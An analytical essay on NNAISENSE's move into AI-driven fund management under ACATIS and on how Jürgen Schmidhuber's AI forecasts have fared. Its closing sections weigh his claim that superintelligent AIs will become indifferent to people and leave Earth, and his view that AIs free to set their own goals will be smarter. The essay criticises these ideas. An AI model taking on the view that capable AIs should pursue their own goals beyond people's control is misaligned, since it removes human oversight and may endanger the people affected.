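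Quantenstein also complicates the claim that NNAISENSE chose projects for their educational value. A year later the company was hoping that the program would pay for future research. A project can both earn money and teach a system something, but fees clearly mattered to the company.

ACATIS started an AI-run share fund in June 2017, according to the fund's web page. The date suggests a connection with Quantenstein, but the fund's later performance is not a reliable measure of NNAISENSE's work. In a December 2024 letter that mentions neither Quantenstein nor NNAISENSE, ACATIS told investors that since its launch the fund had trailed the MSCI World, an index of large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. It had not trailed the version of the index that gives every company equal weight. ACATIS blamed the model's preference for smaller companies and replaced the model with a gated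 recurrent unit, a simpler relative of LSTM that had performed best among 20 models.

The fund's manager, Kevin Endler, wrote in an April report from ACATIS (2026) that AI can't yet learn superhuman skill in portfolio management as it did in the board game Go, because markets change, information is incomplete and there is only one history to learn from. The parking network could practise in a simulator as often as its makers liked, but replaying the 2008 financial crisis many times doesn't give a trading system any new crises to learn from.

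On 2 October 2025 ACATIS announced that it had bought all of NNAISENSE. The purchase gave ACATIS exclusive access to the Large Investing Model and the right to develop it further. According to ACATIS (2025), NNAISENSE kept its headquarters and research in Lugano but would now develop the model only for ACATIS. Gomez said that the company's fundamental research could now go directly into portfolio management. The purchase effectively ended the plan to move from one industry to another, since NNAISENSE now had one customer and one field.

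ACATIS credited the underlying technology to Graves and NNAISENSE. The technology is probably based on Bayesian Flow Networks, though ACATIS did not name them. Florian Trifterer, a partner at NNAISENSE, said at a conference in May 2026 that the model generates thousands of plausible scenarios for the markets. A separate program then looks for the portfolio with the best return for its risk across all the scenarios, according to ACATIS (2026).

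The reason for generating whole scenarios is that a portfolio's risk depends on how its investments move together. Suppose two shares each have an even chance of falling. If they move independently, both fall in a quarter of the scenarios, but if they always move together, both fall in half. Separate forecasts for each share would look the same in either case, even though holding both is much riskier when they move together.

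This arrangement only loosely resembles Schmidhuber's old pairing of a world model that predicts and a controller that acts. A robot's world model has to predict the effects of the robot's own actions, whereas a small fund can usually assume that what it buys won't affect the market. And the Large Investing Model predicts only markets, however many types of financial data it takes in.

NNAISENSE's model had its first public use in May 2026, when ACATIS launched an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange) with 10 million euros of starting money. The model builds a portfolio of about 50 shares from 300 to 350 that human managers have already vetted. People also decide how much to invest in each country, and the division between industries follows the MSCI World index, according to ACATIS's *Clever vorsorgen* (2026). This job is much narrower than that of the completely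 automated manager Masci described in 2017.

The fund held about 15 million euros in late September, according to Trackinsight's *ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF*, while ACATIS manages nearly 9 billion euros in all. The fund's price was 24.97 euros, 3 cents below the price at which ACATIS (2026) had planned to issue it, but four and a half months is too short a time to judge the model.

NNAISENSE also designed a certificate, a tradable security, that invests in 50 shares with borrowed money. According to ACATIS's July report (2026), one of its funds initially put only 1 to 1.5% of its assets into the certificate because the borrowing increases the risk. At the time of the sale, NNAISENSE planned to launch a market-neutral fund soon, which would bet on some shares and against others so that its results depended little on whether the whole market rose. There was no public sign that the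 fund had launched by early December 2026.

### An AI company "for the physical world"?

Schmidhuber has since described NNAISENSE as an AI company "for the physical world" that was perhaps "a bit ahead of time". The company's early statements give some support to the "physical world" description. In January 2017 its stated mission was to go beyond perception and "close the sensory-motor loop", which means building systems whose actions change what their sensors detect next. The company gave chemical plants and autonomous robots as examples.

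He made the same case in an interview, Emerj's *How Robots Learn*, some time after the glassmaker Schott invested. He said most AI at the time was "passive" because it recognised patterns in data it did not influence. NNAISENSE was interested in "active" AI, whose actions affect the data it receives. In a chemical reactor, for instance, the sensors provide incomplete information and no expert knows the best moment to add a catalyst, so the machine has to learn this by acting.

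Schmidhuber's research and the company's business overlapped in his suggestion that AI which invents its own experiments, as a curious baby does, could improve glassmaking. But while a baby's failed experiments usually do little harm, those of a curious machine could ruin a batch of glass or damage a furnace. Such a system would need a good simulator or tight limits on what it could try, and both would restrict its exploration.

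Finance fits the description less well. Work on Quantenstein began in about spring 2015, less than a year after the company was founded, and its DataCareer profile listed steel, finance, mobile devices and autonomous vehicles as early partner industries. The Large Investing Model is also mostly passive by Schmidhuber's distinction. So the physical world was a major interest of the company from early on, but never its only one, and the business that survived was in finance.

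"Ahead of time" could mean that customers weren't ready or that the technology wasn't. Schmidhuber gave some evidence for the first in his interview, recalling that all the calls from investors initially came from the Pacific Rim and that European machine makers became interested only later. But several industrial companies had invested by about the end of 2018, nearly seven years before the sale, so a lack of early interest can't be the whole explanation. If the technology was the problem, the control systems may have failed in real factories, or they may have worked but cost too much to adapt to each one. High adaptation costs would be especially damaging to the original plan, in which skills learned on one contract were supposed to make the next one easier.

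## When did Schmidhuber expect general-purpose AI, and how have his forecasts fared?

Schmidhuber has said that NNAISENSE was a bit ahead of its time, but he seldom said when the right time would come. A few of his forecasts gave a date:

| Forecast made in | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt | 2050 |
| 2017 | Networks with as many connections as the human cortex, at the price of a large network of the time | 2041 |
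| 2017 | AI smarter than people | 2050 |
| 2017 | AI starting to spread across the galaxy | This century |

Most did not:

| Forecast made in | What he expected | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI as smart as a capuchin monkey | A few years |
| April 2017 | AI as smart as a crow or a monkey | "Another few years" |
| June 2017 | AI comparable to human intelligence, and superhuman AI very soon after | "The next few decades" |
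| Late 2017 | AI as smart as a little animal | "Not so many years" |
| 2018 | Robots that learn to assemble a smartphone by show and tell | "The not-so-distant future" |
| 2019 | General-purpose AI | A few years or decades |

Some of the dates are less certain than they seem. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017) gives the year 2050 without quoting Schmidhuber on it. At a summit in June 2017, he said of human-level AI that "no one can say exactly when", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017).

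The robot-factory forecast comes from a talk at a Wired conference, which Afflictor covered in *In 2050 There Will Be Trillions Of Self-Replicating Robot Factories*. Going from one factory to a trillion takes about 40 doublings, so even if the first were running in space by 2040, the number would have to double every three months to reach a trillion by 2050.

Schmidhuber has also pointed to a pattern in history in which the gaps between major turning points keep shrinking, so that the turning points seem to converge around 2040. If each gap is half as long as the one before, gaps of 80, 40, 20, 10 years and so on add up to no more than 160 years. But the pattern depends on which events someone chooses, and it may reflect people's tendency to remember recent events in more detail, a possibility Schmidhuber himself has raised. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show what will happen in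 2040.

The forecast of animal-level AI is the easiest to check because its deadline, a few years after 2016 or 2017, has passed. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, Schmidhuber said that AI had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey, but that he now knew in principle how to get there. In his essay for Falling Walls, he expected human-level AI soon after monkey-level AI.

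AI instead passed people at some of their most abstract work before it could match a small animal at moving around in the world. *The Next Frontier* (Sakana AI, 2026) announced that Schmidhuber had become Chief Scientific Advisor in September 2026 to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company run by David Ha, his co-author on *World Models*. At the company's symposium a month later, he said there was now a superhuman mathematician "behind the screen", but no robot that came close to what a little boy can do with a football, according to Sakana AI (2026). In the Deutsche Telekom interview he noted a similar earlier case, in which computers beat the best chess players in 1997, long before they could recognise objects as well as a small child.

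### The arithmetic behind 2041

Schmidhuber gave the 2041 date in his interview with BCG. He estimated that the human cortex has 100,000 times as many connections as an artificial network of the time. The Falling Walls essay gives the underlying numbers, about a billion connections in the largest LSTMs and more than 100,000 billion in the cortex. He also assumed that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, as he says it has since 1941. The rest is simple:

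100,000 = 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10

5 steps × 5 years = 25 years

Counting from 2016, this gives 2041. The same rule gives 15 steps for the 75 years before 2016, which matches his statement that computing had become a million billion times cheaper.

The largest networks have grown faster than the price trend alone would predict. On that trend, a network that costs the same should have about 100 times as many connections in 2026 as in 2016, or roughly 100 billion. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly equivalent to connections, according to Sakana AI. The cortex has about 36 times as many connections. Developers presumably reached this size early in part by spending more instead of waiting for prices to fall. The comparison is loose because many large models use only some of their parameters at each step, and a biological connection may do more than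 a single parameter can.

The 2041 forecast is only about what a network of a certain size will cost. Someone still has to find a way to train it. Schmidhuber acknowledged this in the Falling Walls essay, where he wrote that LSTM by itself was "not sufficient for a true AI" because it needs a teacher.

Schmidhuber told BCG that existing methods would produce many superhuman results on faster hardware, even without new algorithms. But a system that is superhuman at one task can be useless at another. To forecast general-purpose AI for 2041, he would also have to predict when someone will find the missing algorithm, and he can't infer that from the falling price of computers. He thought the discovery was close, since he believed the essence of intelligence would fit into about ten lines of pseudocode.

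### Would a small team be enough?

In 2018, when NNAISENSE had 25 employees, Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek that "it will only take a small team like ours to make an AGI". He reasoned that his team already had many of the "basic puzzle pieces". The claim makes more sense given his belief that intelligence is simple. If the missing piece is as short as LSTM, which he said takes five lines of code, a few people who find it could build AGI before thousands of engineers who haven't.

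Other researchers were sceptical of his wider vision. In the New York Times article *When A.I. Matures, It May Call Jürgen Schmidhuber ‘Dad’*, Markoff (2016) wrote that some of Schmidhuber's peers rolled their eyes at his view that conscious machines were just around the corner. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, many people in the field thought he overvalued theory and undervalued practical applications. This criticism matters more for the small-team claim, because a team could have the pieces without knowing how to fit them together. Some of the hostility was personal, however, as he was known for interrupting other people's talks to say that his group had done the work first.

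By late 2026, the most broadly capable systems came from laboratories with vast computing budgets. One sign of this was their results on JFinBench, a test that Sakana AI built from six Japanese financial exams. Without tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 93.6, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4. Kimi had reportedly beaten GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark, so the big laboratories' lead showed in a less popular field than coding.

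Even for those laboratories, progress doesn't depend on computing power alone. Takuya Akiba, Sakana AI's chief scientist, cited an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing. Much of the rest goes into trial and error, so he describes progress as computing power multiplied by research efficiency. This gives a small team with good judgement a chance, but not a very good one. If it learns ten times as much from each unit of computing but has a thousandth as much computing, it makes a hundredth of the progress.

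Schmidhuber's reply is that the large laboratories are using his group's ideas. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, traced all three words to work from 1990 and 1991:

- **Generative:** His 1990 curiosity design set two networks against each other.
- **Pre-trained:** In 1991 he published a way to compress long sequences by having a network learn to predict what comes next.
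- **Transformer:** Also in 1991, he published a "fast weight controller", which he says is the same as what researchers in 2020 called a linear Transformer.

The first connection is the weakest, because language models learn mainly by predicting text, not through a contest between two networks. The third is closer, but today's standard Transformer works differently. He explained at the symposium that a text 1,000 times longer requires a million times more computing with the standard version and only 1,000 times more with the linear one. Laboratories have used the standard version despite the extra computing, presumably because it has worked better for them.

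Even if Schmidhuber is right about who published first, publishing an idea is different from making it work at scale. He made a similar distinction when he credited Ha's experiments in *World Models* with showing that world models could be useful in practice. The earlier idea may also differ from the later one. When Schmidhuber raised his earlier work during a 2016 talk on competing networks by the researcher Ian Goodfellow, Goodfellow replied that he didn't find the two very similar. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, answered Schmidhuber's complaints about credit by saying that people had taken his own ideas too, and that this was how science and technology made progress.

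Schmidhuber's own history of the field also counts against the small-team claim. He says little came of the 1991 methods at first because computing was too expensive, and that it has since become ten million times cheaper. If the ideas were ready and only computing power was missing, whoever could buy the most of it had a large advantage.

He still thinks small teams' prospects will improve with time. At the symposium he said that all the trends favour "the little guy", and compared AI to the mobile phone, which was once a luxury in a rich man's Porsche and is now available to almost everyone. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $10 million in ten years. But by then the large laboratories will also be able to buy 100 times as much computing with the same budget. Cheaper computing may therefore let a small team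 build an AGI eventually, but it doesn't help the team build one before the large laboratories do.

Sakana AI is a fairly small company that has relied on larger ones. Its Fugu product gets its performance by coordinating other developers' models, and the company was not due to start pre-training its first model from scratch until December 2026.

### Robots have been slower

In an unusually specific forecast in 2018, Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek that he would be able to talk to a little robot and teach it to assemble a smartphone or make T-shirts by showing it how. In October 2026 he said there was now "an opening" for a robot that could learn by demonstration and reinforcement to operate existing tools and machines. Eight years after the first forecast, he was still describing much the same robot as a future development.

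Schmidhuber has since become more cautious about robots. He estimates that today's robots are three to five times better than those of 30 years ago, an improvement of about 4 to 5.5% a year. Computing, by his rule, improves by 58% a year. "Physical AI is a slow game," he said. Slow progress in robotics also affects his hopes for self-improving AI, which he thinks will need to improve its own hardware.

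At the same event, Sebastian Risi of Sakana AI said that robots controlled by large language models are slow, and that in 18 to 28% of episodes they don't follow the instructions exactly, even when they succeed at the task. His colleague Stefania Druga described a robot arm that at first could not open a drawer or put objects in it. It learned to do both after the team repeatedly showed its controller where it had failed, but only in simulation. Sakana AI is developing world models to solve these problems, so it has a reason to emphasise them. But a company that wants to sell robot technology is also unlikely to understate what robots can already do.

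When he joined the company, Schmidhuber said the future of intelligence is "physical AI powered by World Models". He is involved in its laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which plans to have a language model and a world model work together. Ha said this does not look very different from the controller and world model in Schmidhuber's old papers.

Schmidhuber's original ambition, an artificial scientist, has also progressed further in mathematics than in the physical world. He explained at the symposium that a mathematician starts from known rules and can work entirely on a computer, whereas a physicist has to discover the rules from observations. He expects an AI to first discover a new physical law at roughly the same time as one first composes a melody that ranks with the 100 best in history, but he did not say when.

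### What he expects to happen next

In the near term, Schmidhuber expects machines to take over work that people don't want, such as factory jobs that poor children do "under slavelike conditions". He accepts that many other jobs will disappear too. In the BCG interview, he argued that countries with many robots, such as Japan and Germany, have low unemployment, and that it has always been easier to predict which jobs will disappear than which new ones will replace them. But those robots could do only a few fixed tasks, whereas a machine that could learn to solve almost any problem could also learn the new jobs.

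In the longer term, he expects AIs to become much smarter than people and to lose interest in them. He told BCG that this is a reason not to be afraid:

1. Beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because these are the ones they can work or compete with.
2. Superintelligent AIs will therefore be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs.
3. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

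This argument is flawed because indifference can still do harm. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest have nothing against ants. Ants have survived as a group because they are small, numerous and quick to reproduce, and can live around people. Humans are much larger and need farmland, clean water and a stable climate, all of which an AI might disrupt while pursuing some other goal. People might also be harder to ignore than ants, since they could try to switch an AI off or build a rival to it, and by Schmidhuber's own reasoning, competitors attract attention.

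The closest he comes to a reply is to say that most AIs will leave Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that wants energy and materials will find far more in space. This gives AIs a reason to expand beyond Earth, but not necessarily to leave it alone. They would have to build their first rockets and factories here, and nearby resources might be useful even if space has far more.

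In the Falling Walls essay he added that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". This suggests they would have some reason to preserve life, but perhaps only for a while. He also expects many kinds of AI with partly conflicting goals, rather than one that dominates everything. That might stop any single AI from taking over, though competition between them could still endanger people.

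His lack of worry also depends on what he values. He told Deutsche Telekom that people should be delighted to be part of a process that takes the universe to "a higher level of complexity", even if they are no longer the summit of creation. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to people could accept all his forecasts and still be afraid. In 2024 he said that AIs that weren't free to set their own goals would never be as smart as those that were. If so, people would have the least control over the goals of the most capable AIs.
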